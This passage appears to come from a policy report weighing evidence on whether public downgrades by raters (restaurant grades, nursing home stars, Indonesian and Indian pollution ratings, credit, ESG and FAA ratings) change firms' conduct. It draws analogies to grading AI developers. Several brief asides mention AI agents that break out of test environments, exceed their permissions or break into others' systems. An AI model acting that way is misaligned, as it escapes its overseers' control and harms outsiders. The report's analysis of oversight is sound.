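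New York City introduced restaurant letter grades in 2010. Firestone and Hedberg (2018), in *Restaurant Inspection Letter Grades and Salmonella Infections, New York, New York, USA*, found that salmonella infections in the city then fell by 5.3% a year relative to the rest of the state. But infections in the counties around the city fell by 7.5% a year, almost as fast as the 8.8% in the city itself.

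Firestone and Hedberg suggested that commuters had benefited from cleaner restaurants in New York City. This is more plausible than the same argument about Southern California, since about 550,000 people commute into Manhattan from outside the city. However, New York had also changed how often it inspected restaurants, raised their risk of fines and offered more training. Firestone and Hedberg acknowledged that they couldn't tell which change mattered most and had shown only an association.

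Comparisons between health agencies also suggest that public grades make restaurants safer, but this is weak evidence. US agencies that post inspection results at the restaurant report 0.29 outbreaks per 1,000 establishments, compared with 0.7 for those that post them only online and 1.0 for those that don't disclose them. Agencies that post grades may also be better at preventing outbreaks in other ways.

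### Yelp's warning about the worst restaurants

Grade cards reward good restaurants as well as exposing bad ones. Yelp, a customer review website, worked with the city of San Francisco and the economists Dai and Luca to test something closer to a conspicuous downgrade. Their paper, *Digitizing Disclosure* (2020), describes the results. Yelp first added the city's hygiene scores to restaurants' pages, but gave them little space, and visitors had to click to see a restaurant's full history.

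In October 2015 Yelp began testing a pop-up box for restaurants with poor scores. The box opened with "Consumer Alert: Poor Food Safety Score!", according to Food Safety Magazine's *Yelp Beta Tests Poor Restaurant Inspection Alerts* (2015). It covered the bottom 5% of restaurants, and Dai and Luca put the cutoff at a score of 70 in their online appendix.

Posting the scores reduced purchase intentions at low-scoring restaurants by 12% compared with others, and the alert reduced them by a further 9%, according to an earlier abstract of *Digitizing Disclosure*. Dai and Luca measured purchase intentions by what people did on Yelp, such as calling a restaurant, looking up directions or visiting its website. Take-out orders, which are actual sales, fell by 12.8% after the alert.

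The Manhattan Institute's *Restaurant Hygiene and Social Media* reports a larger drop in reservations and deliveries, roughly 20%, and attributes it to the alert. That figure may combine the two stages, since a 12% fall followed by a 9% fall comes to about 20%.

The city's judgement of these restaurants was just as harsh before the alert, so the extra loss came from making that judgement more visible. A similar warning about an AI developer would have to appear where people choose a chatbot, and an app store would have to agree to show it.

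Restaurants that received an alert were also less likely to receive a second one. They may have cleaned up, but chance would produce some of the same pattern. A restaurant that scores in the bottom 5% was often inspected on an unusually bad day, and will tend to score better next time with or without a Yelp alert. The fair comparison is with restaurants that scored equally badly but got no alert. Even then, a better score could come from a more generous inspector, and it would not by itself show that fewer diners got sick.

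Louisville, Kentucky, provides further evidence on conduct. The city already published hygiene scores on its own website when it announced in June 2013 that Yelp would show them too, making them easier to find. Makofske (2020), in *The Effect of Information Salience on Product Quality*, estimated that inspectors then deducted between 9% and 14% fewer points from independent restaurants.

Independent restaurants may have had the most to gain because chains already had a reputation to protect. Jin and Leslie reported in the magazine *Choices* that chain restaurants in Los Angeles were cleaner on average than others before the city introduced its cards. Franchised branches were less clean than those the chain owned. A franchisee who cuts spending on cleaning keeps all the savings but shares the damage to the brand with every other branch, much as AI developers share the blame for one another's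 incidents.

Yelp later tested the pop-up in Chicago and Los Angeles, according to Marketing Dive. Leslie cautioned against assuming that grades would work as well in every industry as they did for restaurants. He told Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2005) that some people want the cheapest health insurer and others the best care, so a single grade would mean different things to them. He also thought insurers might change their behaviour to suit the grading criteria even where the criteria were poor.

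### Stars for nursing homes

The US government began publishing information about nursing homes on its Nursing Home Compare website in 1998. For the first ten years, people choosing a home seem to have made little use of it. Grabowski and Town (2011), in *Does Information Matter?*, studied new quality measures that were published in some pilot states before the rest. They compared homes whose measures were already public with homes whose measures weren't, and found no meaningful effect on market share. Werner and colleagues (2012) found that patients did choose homes with better reports but, according to Ho and colleagues, described the effect as "minimal".

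In 2008 the government combined the information about nursing homes into ratings of one to five stars. According to the Center for Medicare Advocacy's summary of Werner, Konetzka and Polsky (2016), admissions then rose at five-star homes and fell at one-star homes. Much of the underlying information had been public for years, so the simpler format seems to have mattered, as the pop-up did on Yelp. But the government introduced the stars nationwide at once, so there was no group of unrated homes for comparison.

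These findings are about sales. If families move from bad nursing homes to good ones, residents may be safer on average even if no home improves. But good homes have limited beds and can choose whom to admit. A five-star home may use its popularity to attract more profitable residents, leaving poorer ones in the homes that families avoid. Something like this happened in heart surgery. According to Ho and colleagues, Dranove and colleagues (2003) concluded that public report cards had done more harm than good because hospitals selected their patients.

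Higher star ratings don't necessarily mean better care. Nursing homes supply some of the figures themselves, and they prepare for inspections. On the day when staffing peaks, nurses work about 10 more hours per home than usual, and nurse assistants 6 to 7 more. Residents presumably get better care that day, but an inspector who sees it will overestimate the care they usually get.

Even a rating that influences new customers may do little for existing ones. Justice in Aging's *Recommendation 1 Revise Care Compare Website to Educate Empower Consumers* (2022) argued that nursing home ratings do little to help people once they have moved in. Frail residents can't switch homes as easily as diners can switch restaurants. If a downgrade reduces new admissions, the home also has less money to spend on the residents who stay. A business that has built its products around one AI model faces a milder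 version of the same problem.

### The abuse icon

In October 2019 the government's website began to show a red circle with a hand in it beside nursing homes with certain citations for abuse. This mark comes close to a downgrade triggered by an incident. The citations include those for abuse, neglect or exploitation that harmed a resident, according to *Important Update to Nursing Home Compare Will Enable Public to I.D. Facilities* (2019), an alert from LTCCC and CMA, two groups that campaign for patients and residents.

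The icon also caps a home's star ratings. LeadingAge's *5-Star Quality Rating System Updates, October 2019* (2019) explained that a home with the icon can have no more than two stars for health inspections, and therefore no more than four overall. Even excellent staffing can't raise the overall rating to five. The AI Safety Index has no such cap.

LeadingAge, which represents nursing homes, objected that the red hand icon could mislead the public because it relied on a flawed inspection system. It argued that inspectors interpret the rules inconsistently. If so, a firm's grade might depend partly on who inspected it, as with New York's restaurants. A mistaken red hand would do more damage than a mistaken B in a restaurant window because it is a harsher label.

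No well-known study has measured whether the icon reduces admissions or abuse. Researchers could compare homes whose citations just met the threshold with homes whose citations fell just short, before and after October 2019. But they would have only a few months of data after that date before the coronavirus pandemic disrupted nursing homes. They would also struggle to separate the icon's effect from the effect of the lower star rating, since a home gets the icon and loses stars at the same time.

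Measuring abuse would be harder still. If citations fell after 2019, homes might have protected residents better, or staff might have reported less abuse. The grade is based on citations, so their number can't also be used as evidence that the grade worked.

### Retesting old cars

The evidence on cars is mostly anecdotal. Euro NCAP, Europe's main crash-testing programme, usually rates a model when it is new and makes its tests harder every few years. It gave the Fiat Punto five stars in 2005. It retested the Punto in December 2017 and gave it zero stars, a first for any car.

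The Punto's rating fell because Euro NCAP had raised its standard over those twelve years and now expected equipment, such as automatic braking, that the old design lacked. The car itself had not become more dangerous. It is useful for buyers to know that a product has fallen behind its rivals, but a downgrade for that reason is different from one over a newly discovered fault. An AI rater that toughens its tests each year will issue both kinds, and readers will need to know which kind each downgrade is.

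Fiat stopped making the Punto in 2018, but the car was old and due for retirement, so the rating may not have been the reason. The same doubt applies to the Rover 100, a small British car that did very badly in Euro NCAP's first published tests in February 1997. Rover ended production within about a year, but the design dated from 1980.

Fiat's smaller Panda shows that a terrible grade does not always finish a car, despite the stories of the Punto and the Rover. Euro NCAP gave the Panda zero stars in December 2018, a year after giving the Punto the same rating. Fiat kept making it, and it remained the best-selling car in Italy for years. Some buyers may not have known about the rating, and others may have cared more about the price.

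The Tesla cases of 2018 and 2021 are anecdotes too, but they are better evidence about the company's conduct, because testers measured the Model 3's braking before and after the update. A shorter stopping distance on a test track is still a test score. To show that the update prevented injuries, researchers would need to compare crashes involving cars with and without it, and account for who was driving and where.

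## Did public ratings change firms whose harms fell on other people?

Public ratings probably made some polluters cleaner, even where their customers had little reason to care. In Indonesia and India, the dirtiest factories improved most after receiving public ratings. In the United States, employers broke fewer safety rules after the government publicised a serious violation at a workplace nearby. But the law already limited most of this conduct, so fear of enforcement may explain part of the effect.

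A dirty restaurant puts its customers at risk, but a polluting paper mill doesn't endanger the publishers that buy its paper. When companies pollute, their market value also falls by little more than the legal penalty. A pollution rating therefore has to work mainly through neighbours, employees and officials, or through managers' embarrassment. A lower grade for an AI developer would have to work in the same way if the victims never used its models.

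### Indonesia's five colours

By the early 1990s Indonesia had legal limits on industrial water pollution but could hardly enforce them. The environmental regulator, BAPEDAL, never imposed a fine, and the authorities lost 90% of environmental and health cases in court, according to García, Afsah and Sterner (2008), in *What Kinds of Firms Are More Sensitive to Public Disclosure Programs*. In June 1995 BAPEDAL launched PROPER, the Program for Pollution Control Evaluation and Rating, which gave each factory one of five colours:

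- Black: the factory made virtually no effort to control its pollution.
- Red: it made some effort but exceeded the legal limits.
- Blue: it met the limits and reported reasonably often.
- Green: it polluted at no more than half the limit and maintained its equipment well.
- Gold: it polluted at less than 5% of the limit and met international standards for clean technology.

BAPEDAL thought that raw figures would confuse the public, and that a pass-or-fail grade would treat a factory that narrowly missed the limit the same as one that made no effort. BAPEDAL itself picked the largest polluters to rate, and they could not opt out.

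In June 1995 BAPEDAL privately told 187 factories their colour ratings and warned them that it would publish updated ratings in December. Managers had not thought the agency capable of this. In a book on the programme, Afsah, Blackman and colleagues recount that some managers thought the regulator knew more about their plants than the engineers did. The World Bank (1996) reported that the environment minister named the polluters on 29 December. BAPEDAL released the results one industry at a time to keep the press interested.

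García López, Sterner and Afsah (2004), in *Public Disclosure of Industrial Pollution*, followed 168 factories through four rounds of ratings.

| Round | Black | Red | Blue | Green | Share meeting the legal standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1995 (private) | 6 | 103 | 55 | 4 | 35% |
| December 1995 | 3 | 95 | 67 | 3 | 42% |
| July 1997 | 3 | 77 | 81 | 7 | 52% |
| June 1998 | 1 | 91 | 70 | 6 | 45% |

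No factory earned gold. In early 1996 the World Bank accurately described the fall in black ratings as a 50% reduction in very serious offenders, but the number of factories rated black had only fallen from six to three.

The totals understate how many factories changed rating. Between June and December 1995, 28 factories rose from black or red to blue, while 17 blue factories fell below the legal standard. Some factories close to the limit would probably have changed colour without the programme, because their pollution varies from month to month.

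Compliance slipped in 1998, during the Asian financial crisis, when many factories had more urgent problems than their colour rating. PROPER collapsed that year, and the government revived it in 2002.

### Rated and unrated factories

A rise in compliance doesn't prove that the ratings caused it, since Indonesian industry might have been getting cleaner anyway. García, Sterner and Afsah (2007), in *Public disclosure of industrial pollution*, addressed this by measuring the pollution itself. The 2004 version of their study used readings from June 1993 to June 1997, two years on each side of the launch, and included factories that PROPER did not rate. It had data on 132 factories, 76 of them in PROPER, for one standard measure, the oxygen that bacteria need to break down the waste.

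If $E_{it}$ is the concentration of pollution in factory *i*'s waste water in month *t*, the model is

$$\ln E_{it} = a_i + b_s t + c\,R_{it} + d_1 P^{(1)}_{it} + d_6 P^{(6)}_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here $a_i$ allows for each factory's usual level of pollution and $b_s$ for the trend in its industry. $R$ is 1 if the factory took the reading itself and 0 if an official did. $P^{(1)}$ switches from 0 to 1 one month after a factory joins PROPER, and $P^{(6)}$ does the same after six months, so $d_1$ is the immediate effect of joining and $d_6$ is any further effect. $\varepsilon_{it}$ is the remaining variation.

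Among factories with poor records before 1995, the estimates were −0.178 for $d_1$ and −0.212 for $d_6$. Together they give

$$e^{-0.178-0.212} - 1 \approx -0.32$$

or a 32% fall in pollution. A second measure of oxygen demand gave 33%. Factories with good records did not react at first, and their later improvement lost statistical significance in some checks that used a shorter period.

The immediate effect alone was a cut of about 16%. For the factories that joined at the start, this came before BAPEDAL had published any polluter's name, so they were responding to a private grade and a deadline. An AI developer might likewise start repairs on seeing a draft of its lower grade, provided it believed the rater would publish it.

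BAPEDAL did not choose the rated factories at random, although García López and colleagues found no systematic difference between them and the others. Each of the four estimates for the dirtier factories is only 2.1 to 2.5 times its standard error, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Factories could also lower the concentration of their waste by adding water. The incomplete data on water flow suggest that it rose by no more than 10%. If concentration fell by 32% and flow rose by 10%, total waste still fell by about 25%.

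Self-reported readings were also lower than official ones, by 13% at factories with poor records and 24% at factories with good records. The model accounts for this bias, but only because BAPEDAL took its own samples. The Future of Life Institute has no such check on what AI developers tell it.

Despite these doubts, PROPER gives better evidence of reduced harm than a rise in grades would, because the study measured the pollution that factories discharged.

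### Why the worst factories improved most

This pattern may be consistent with Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn's model, in which a firm with a bad reputation has little reason to improve when the market learns only from bad news. PROPER also produced good news, because BAPEDAL rated factories repeatedly and the public could see when a red factory had turned blue.

The first cuts in pollution were also the cheapest, because a factory that had never tried to control its waste could do a lot by changing how it ran its existing equipment, while a clean one might need to buy new machinery. The rating scale added to this difference, since a red factory only had to reach the legal limit to rise a grade and a blue one had to get down to half that limit. Nabiel Makarim, the official who conceived PROPER, also argued that Indonesians dread losing face, so bad publicity would move managers more than praise.

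AI developers with low grades can also make some easy fixes, such as publishing a whistleblower policy. Containing an agent that can break out of its test environment is likely to be much harder, so the 32% improvement factories made with their waste water doesn't give a rater good reason to expect the same there.

### Who put pressure on the factories?

In their 2008 paper, García and colleagues used the ratings of 145 factories to look for the kinds that responded most. They estimated how a factory's ownership, location, size, industry and first grade affected its chance of getting a higher grade. (The journal version appeared in 2009 as *Which Firms are More Sensitive to Public Disclosure Schemes for Pollution Control?*)

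Factories with foreign shareholders improved most often. Among factories that broke the limits in June 1995, eight of the nine with foreign shareholders had a better rating by July 1997, compared with 29 of the 76 private Indonesian factories and five of the ten state-owned ones. After allowing for other characteristics, foreign ownership raised the chance of an improvement by 35 percentage points compared with private Indonesian ownership. However, the foreign group is small, and the estimates for it did not differ significantly from those for state-owned factories.

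García and colleagues suggest several reasons. Under President Suharto, who ruled until 1998, private Indonesian firms had the best political connections, and a campaigner who attacked one could expect resistance from politicians and the press. Attacking a multinational was easier. Foreign owners also had better access to credit and cleaner technology, and head offices abroad could learn from the colours how their local managers were behaving. The data can't separate these explanations. If political protection was the main reason, an AI developer with friends in government could ignore its grade. If head offices were learning something new, a downgrade could be useful to a board of directors that knows little about its own company's testing.

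Location also mattered at first. A factory on Java, the crowded and relatively rich main island, was 20 percentage points more likely to improve in the first six months than one in a thinly populated province. After 25 months there was no clear difference, perhaps because pressure took longer to build elsewhere.

Customers probably had little influence on the improvement. Most of the factories made goods for other manufacturers, and jobs were too scarce for workers to make demands. In a 1998 survey by Blackman and colleagues, the influences managers most often ranked first or second included pressure from communities and the news media, and their own greater awareness of environmental problems. BAPEDAL gave each factory a one-page checklist of its performance, and managers said it had shown them faults they hadn't known about. A private audit might therefore have achieved some of the same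 improvement without public shame.

An AI developer's staff usually know more about its models than any rater does, so they would learn less from a grade. The people harmed by one AI model may also live in many countries and never learn of each other, unlike people who live beside a polluted river, who share a grievance and know which factory to protest at.

### India's paper mills

PROPER is a government programme, so it is an imperfect precedent for the grades given by the Future of Life Institute, which has no legal powers. India's Green Rating Project is a closer precedent because a research and campaigning group in Delhi, the Centre for Science and Environment, runs it. The group awards companies up to five green leaves for environmental performance.

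Powers, Blackman and colleagues (2011), in *Does Disclosure Reduce Pollution?*, used detailed survey data from the country's largest pulp and paper plants and found that, as in Indonesia, the ratings led dirty plants to cut their pollution significantly but had no such effect on cleaner ones. Plants in richer communities responded more, which again suggests pressure from neighbours. Companies that owned only one plant also responded more.

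The result shows that a rater can change firms' conduct without the power to punish them. But the mills still had to obey pollution rules, and officials could read the ratings too, so ratings might not work without law. It is also hard to find a comparable unrated group, because there were few large mills and the same campaign could have targeted any of them.

How the single-plant finding applies to AI is unclear. A company like Anthropic or OpenAI depends on one family of models, so it can't dismiss a bad grade as a problem at one site among many. Google and Meta may find that easier because they have huge businesses outside AI.

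### The missing results from Maharashtra

Neither study could show how much of a rating's effect came from what managers learned from it and how much from their fear of its publication. Researchers designed a trial in the Indian state of Maharashtra to separate the two. The AEA RCT Registry's *Clearing the Air* (2017) describes the plan, in which the state's pollution regulator would rate factories from one to five stars on the soot and dust they emitted. Of the first 198 factories, a random draw assigned 79 to have their stars shown on a public website, 40 to receive them privately, and 79 to remain unrated for comparison.

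Comparing the private group with the unrated group would measure the value to a firm of knowing its own rating, and comparing the public group with the private group would measure the added pressure of publicity. *Clearing the air*, a project page from the research organisation International Growth Centre, adds that the researchers also wanted to find out whether publishing ratings led officials to enforce the law more or less.

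The state launched the scheme on 5 June 2017 as a trial due to end in December 2018. It was aimed at the just under 1,000 plants with more than 250 million rupees of capital investment, according to EPIC India's *Information Disclosure to Improve Environmental Regulation*. Sudarshan, Greenstone and colleagues (2024) reported in *Strengthening Environmental Regulations Through Transparency* that over 400 plants had enrolled and that the states of Odisha and Jharkhand had launched similar schemes. Neither that paper nor EPIC India's summary of the pilot gives a figure for the effect on pollution. The scheme's spread shows that regulators liked it, but doesn't show that it made the air cleaner.

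Even a published result from the star-rating trial might be inconclusive. With one reading from each factory, a comparison of 79 public and 40 private ratings would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.54 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting anything smaller. A difference of that size would be large. IGC's *Innovative regulations to reduce pollution* reports that plants in a separate Indian experiment, on the accuracy of pollution audits, cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations. Repeated readings and the factories added later would make the trial more sensitive, but researchers can't simply extend the comparison, because the control plants are due to be enrolled after the pilot.

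Nobody could run a trial that rates some AI developers and leaves others unrated for comparison. The latest AI Safety Index covers only nine companies, and they watch one another so closely that the unrated ones would react to the others' grades.

### Press releases about dangerous workplaces

Johnson (2020) set out to measure that kind of reaction in *Regulation by Shaming*. In 2009, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US regulator of workplace safety, began issuing a press release whenever an inspection led to a penalty above a cut-off of $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region.

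A workplace with a penalty just above the cutoff for a press release is likely to be much like one just below it. Johnson used this to separate the effect of publicity from the effect of the penalty. He compared what inspectors later found at other workplaces near a publicised violator with what they found at those near a violator whose penalty was just below the cutoff.

An OSHA press release about violations at one workplace reduced violations by 73% at others in the same industry within five kilometres, and injuries fell too. Johnson estimated that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much.

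These figures measure how much publicity deterred other companies. They don't measure whether the company named in the press release fixed its own faults, which is the first thing most people would want from a downgrade. But a rater might reasonably care more about the effect on other companies. If OpenAI's downgrade led Google DeepMind and Meta to check how they contain their agents, it could prevent harm even if OpenAI did nothing.

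The figure of 210 inspections won't carry over to AI, because it adds up small improvements at many workplaces and so depends on how many there are. Suppose a press release prevents a tenth of a violation at each of 200 workplaces, or 20 in all. The same effect on each of eight rival AI developers would prevent fewer than one. Each developer can do far more damage than a typical workplace, so preventing one failure might still be worth a great deal, but we can't tell how much from Johnson's estimate.

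Johnson's evidence suggests that employers were trying to avoid trouble with their workers, and the effect was stronger where unions were stronger. Those workers were the likely victims, and the employer also needed them. They could demand higher pay for dangerous work, organise or leave. A stranger whose systems an AI agent breaks into can't do any of this. AI developers' employees have sometimes pressed for safety on behalf of outsiders, as Google employees did over military work, but they have less at stake personally than a worker beside an unguarded machine.

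A press release also differs from a lower grade because it reports an official finding and a specific penalty. It reminds other employers that inspectors are active nearby, and some may have improved their practices for that reason.

### Large companies with poor environmental ratings

Most of the factories and workplaces in these studies were much smaller than a leading AI developer. *How Firms Respond to Being Rated* (Chatterji and Toffel, 2010) covers several hundred American companies, many of them large. They were rated by KLD, which scored companies for investors who wanted to avoid irresponsible ones. When KLD expanded its coverage, it rated many companies for the first time, so Chatterji and Toffel could track those companies' toxic emissions before and after.

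Companies that received a poor first rating later cut their emissions more than companies with better ratings or none. The response was strongest where improvements were cheap and in heavily regulated industries.

A first rating is not a downgrade. Also, as with Yelp's alerts, some companies would have improved by chance after an unusually bad year. Comparing rated companies with unrated ones removes this bias only if the unrated ones had been just as dirty.

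Investors were KLD's customers, so they are the obvious source of pressure. García López and colleagues describe an older study by Konar and Cohen of 130 American firms that supports this. In that study, bad publicity about toxic emissions went with falling share prices, and the firms whose shares fell most then cut their emissions the most. But a rating can also work without investors selling, since a manager may order a cheap repair to avoid an awkward question at a shareholders' meeting.

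This is the most encouraging result for AI raters in one respect, because it concerns a private firm's ratings of big listed companies. But those companies already had to report their toxic emissions to the government each year, so outsiders could check for improvement against a measure that KLD did not control. AI developers publish nothing comparable about how often their agents exceed their permissions.

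### How much did the threat of enforcement matter?

Accounts of PROPER differ on whether its ratings had legal consequences. García and colleagues say it had no sanctions beyond publicity. Development Asia's *Reducing Upstream Waste through Public Disclosure* says that factories rated blue, red or black faced legal enforcement as well as public pressure. That is probably too broad, since blue factories met the legal standard, but a red or black rating did make it public that a factory was breaking the law.

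BAPEDAL's record in court gave managers little to fear in 1995. But they had just learned that it held detailed technical information on their plants, and García López and colleagues point out that collecting such information signals that the authorities are becoming more serious. A manager might clean up in case the government next brought a prosecution it could win.

The connection is clearer elsewhere. British Columbia's environment ministry publishes a list of polluters. According to García López and colleagues, Foulon and colleagues studied 15 pulp and paper firms there and found that the list strengthened the effect of fines and penalties. In the Indian audit experiment, all the cuts in pollution came from the highest-polluting plants, which ran the greatest risk of punishment. More accurate information seems to have worked in India by making punishment more likely.

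An AI grade can have the same kind of support when it concerns something a court or regulator is already pursuing, such as the Hugging Face break-in, over which California has sued OpenAI. But much of what the Future of Life Institute grades, including plans for controlling far more capable systems, goes beyond what most laws require. A developer marked down for a weak control plan has less reason to expect a fine than a factory rated red in Indonesia did, even though the Indonesian regulator lost nine cases in ten.

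## Do downgrades work better when others are bound to act on them?

Downgrades usually put more pressure on a firm when others are bound to act on them. If a rule or contract attaches a consequence to a lower grade, such as a ban on new routes for an airline, the firm loses business even when its customers don't know about the grade. But a severe consequence can hurt customers or ruin a firm that could have repaired the fault, and a rater who foresees this may hesitate to lower the grade.

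In Indonesia and India, researchers couldn't fully separate the effect of publicity from the effect of factories' fear of the law. The two are easier to separate in credit ratings, aviation and web security, because someone has decided in advance what must follow a downgrade.

### Credit ratings

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. The best-known agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), use a scale of letters. Bonds rated in the upper part of the scale are "investment grade", and the rest are "speculative grade", or junk. Regulations and funds' own rules stop many investors from holding much junk, so when a company is downgraded from investment grade to junk, some of them have to sell its bonds or stop buying them.

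Share prices fall when a rating agency announces a downgrade of a company's bonds but don't react to an upgrade. *The effect of bond rating changes on common stock prices* (Holthausen and Leftwich, 1986) was among the first papers to find this, according to Kim's *Bankruptcy Probability Changes and the Differential Informativeness of Bond Upgrades and Downgrades*. A likely reason is that companies announce their good news themselves, so investors learn little from an upgrade. If AI grades work the same way, a developer that loses customers over a downgrade may not win them back when it regains the grade.

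Bond prices react to both kinds of change. Hand, Holthausen and Leftwich (1992), in *The Effect of Bond Rating Agency Announcements on Bond and Stock Prices*, also studied S&P's Credit Watch list, which names borrowers whose rating is under review. Bond prices moved when S&P added a company to the list, once the researchers had separated the additions investors expected from the ones they didn't. An AI rater that needs weeks to investigate an incident could likewise announce a review at once and decide on the grade later. Some of the effects weakened when Hand and colleagues excluded announcements that coincided with other news, so part of the apparent reaction to a rating may be a reaction to the event behind it.

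These price movements don't show how much of the loss comes from rules that require others to act on a downgrade. *The Effect of Bond Rating Changes on Bond Price Performance* used traders' month-end quotes from 1985 to 1995 and found that downgrades had far larger effects on junk-rated companies than on investment-grade ones. Rules that keep investors away from junk bonds could explain some of the difference. But the risk of default also rises steeply towards the bottom of the scale, so a downgrade there would be worse news even if no rule mentioned ratings.

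Companies also change how they borrow. Kisgen (2009), in *Do Firms Target Credit Ratings or Leverage Levels?*, found that in the year after a downgrade, companies raised less debt relative to equity than other companies, by about 1.5% to 2% of their assets. Upgrades had no such effect. Companies that fell to junk were about twice as likely as others to reduce their debt. The effect of a downgrade was also larger where it affected access to commercial paper, a cheap form of short-term borrowing mostly open to highly rated companies.

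The response was therefore strongest where a lower grade cut off a source of money. That fits the idea that downgrades work largely through the consequences attached to them, but lenders may simply have turned the companies away, rather than the companies choosing to repair their finances.

Kisgen's later work comes closer to separating the two. Moody's adjusts a company's reported debt before rating it. Kisgen (2018), in *The Real and Financial Effects of Credit Ratings*, found that changes to these adjustments affected how companies borrowed and invested, especially if they were near the investment-grade line or had bond contracts that gave lenders new rights after a downgrade (rating triggers). In 2006 Moody's changed several of its methods, and companies' borrowing and investment changed in 2007. Because a change of method gives investors no new facts about a company, this is good evidence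 that firms respond to the grade itself and the consequences attached to it. It is weaker evidence that they became safer, since a firm can adjust its accounts to suit a formula.

### How a trigger can turn a downgrade into a crisis

Triggers differ greatly in severity. Suppose a company has $200 million in cash and a $500 million loan due in five years, and an agency lowers its rating by one step. If the loan contract adds one percentage point of interest after a downgrade, the company pays an extra $5 million a year. If the contract instead lets the lender demand full repayment, the company has to find another $300 million immediately, from new lenders who know about the downgrade. It could go bankrupt even though it would have repaid the loan on schedule.

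In September 2008, contract clauses tied to its credit rating turned real mortgage losses at American International Group (AIG), then one of the world's largest insurers, into an emergency that it had to solve within hours. AIG had sold protection against losses on mortgage investments, under contracts that required it to hand over more collateral if its rating fell. The main agencies downgraded it on 15 September. AIG could not find the cash, and the next day the US Federal Reserve agreed to lend it up to $85 billion.

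An agency that knows about such clauses has a reason to put off a downgrade. Jankowitsch, Ottonello and Subrahmanyam (2015) report that, after the financial crisis, critics blamed both the agencies and the regulations that relied on their ratings for grades that were too generous and often out of date. They found that rating changes had given bond investors little information before the crisis, particularly about financial firms. The agencies also had a conflict of interest because the borrowers paid them, so fear of setting off a crisis doesn't fully explain the poor ratings.

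### ESG ratings and investment funds

Investors are less strictly bound to act on ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) risks. Some funds promise their clients a portfolio that does well on ESG, and the easiest way for a fund manager to show that the fund keeps this promise is to point to a rating.

*The Economic Impact of ESG Ratings* (Berg, Heeb and Kölbel, 2023) studied 3,665 listed US companies and about 4,700 changes in their MSCI ratings between 2013 and 2020. MSCI, a financial data provider, scores each company from zero to ten against others in its industry, then converts the score into one of seven letter grades. A company can drop a grade because its conduct got worse, because its rivals improved, or because MSCI changed its view of which issues matter.

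Two years after a downgrade, funds with an explicit ESG aim held 13.1% less of the company than a month before it. After an upgrade, they held 17.1% more. The change was gradual, whereas news about a company's prospects usually affects trading within days. Berg and colleagues concluded that managers were using the ratings mainly to comply with their funds' mandates. They also compared five raters and found that once they had accounted for MSCI's rating, the other four did not help explain what the funds held. A downgrade may go almost unnoticed if no mandate depends on that rater's grades.

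Over the year after a downgrade, the company's shares also returned 2.37% less than they otherwise would have, and the gap reached 3.78% after 19 months. The ESG funds in the study are unlikely to have caused this by selling, because they had about $71 billion to invest and owned only about 0.03% of a typical company. In a company worth $10 billion, that is a $3 million stake. Selling 13.1% of it would put about $400,000 of shares on the market over two years, whereas a 2.37% price fall would cost the company's shareholders $237 million. Other investors must have been selling, perhaps because they also followed MSCI's rating, or because whatever had lowered the rating was hurting the company anyway.

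The companies themselves hardly changed. Their capital spending did not change after downgrades, and neither did MSCI's scores for how they managed environmental and social issues. Only the governance score improved after downgrades, and it got worse after upgrades. Berg and colleagues suggest that governance is cheaper and less controversial to reform. This pattern could also arise by chance, as with the restaurants that received Yelp's alerts.

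Specific bad news may do more to change companies' conduct. Berg and colleagues contrast their result with a study by Gantchev, Giannetti and Li (2022), which found that companies in many countries improved their environmental and social practices after negative press coverage of those practices. This suggests that a downgrade may work better if it names the incident and the fault than if it only lowers an average across dozens of indicators.

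Investors can also react to a lower rating that contains no news. Rzeźnik, Hanley and Pelizzon (2022), in *Investor Reliance on ESG Ratings and Stock Price Performance*, studied what happened when Sustainalytics, which later rated Anthropic as high risk, recalibrated its whole ESG method. When a company's rating dropped by one standard deviation, its share price fell by about 1% in a month, although nothing about the company had changed. The effect was temporary and came largely from small private investors who relied blindly on the ratings. The affected companies responded by buying back their own shares, which supports the share price but doesn't improve safety.

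### When a country's airlines lose the right to expand

In aviation, grades are tied more closely to consequences. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assesses whether other countries supervise their airlines to the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency. The FAA has published the results since 1994, placing countries that meet the standards in Category 1 and the others in Category 2.

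Airlines from a Category 2 country can keep their existing flights to the United States, under closer inspection, but can't add any. US airlines also have to stop selling seats under their own names on those airlines' flights, an arrangement called code-sharing. The rating doesn't affect domestic flights or flights to other countries. Because it grades the national regulator, a careful airline loses the same rights as a careless one and can get them back only if its government acts.

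The FAA had worried since 2009 that India's aviation regulator had far too few staff, and it warned that it might downgrade the country. The Indian cabinet committed to recruiting more than 500 people, and India passed its next audit and kept its Category 1 rating. Afterwards the regulator became lax while its leadership kept changing, according to AviTrader's *FAA restores India’s Category 1 aviation safety rating* (2015). The FAA audited it in September 2013, returned in December to check the corrections, and downgraded India on 31 January 2014, as a minister told the upper house of parliament, the Rajya Sabha (2014).

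The law firm Pillsbury noted that United and American Airlines ended their code-shares with the Indian airline Jet Airways soon afterwards. The rating barred them from continuing, so they did not need to judge Jet Airways' safety themselves.

In December 2014 the FAA's auditors examined eight areas of the work of India's regulator and raised 12 findings, mainly about hiring and training flight inspectors, certifying flying schools and inspecting foreign maintenance firms. The regulator presented its corrections in final talks on 30 and 31 March, according to the Ministry of Civil Aviation's *Monthly Summary for the Month of March, 2015* (2015). The FAA restored India's Category 1 rating in April, 14 months after the downgrade. Hiring the inspectors had been the main difficulty, according to AIN's *FAA Restores India's Safety Ranking* (2015). Business Standard's *India's aviation safety rating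 upgraded by U.S. regulator* reported one industry analyst's warning that the weaknesses could return unless India restructured the regulator and put a technical professional in charge.

Mexico took twice as long to regain its rating. The FAA downgraded it on 25 May 2021 after finding several breaches of the international standards, according to the FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Announces Results of Mexico's Safety Assessment* (2021). Mexico's president, Andrés Manuel López Obrador, said the decision was meant to help US airlines, and his aviation agency complained that the FAA had carried out its review during the pandemic, when staff were unavailable. BNamericas' *Mexico looks to recover air safety rating after FAA clips its wings* reported both objections. Mexico still had to satisfy the FAA, and was falling short even after seven further reviews, according to Mexico News Daily's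 *Mexico continues to fall short on aviation safety*. It regained Category 1 on 14 September 2023.

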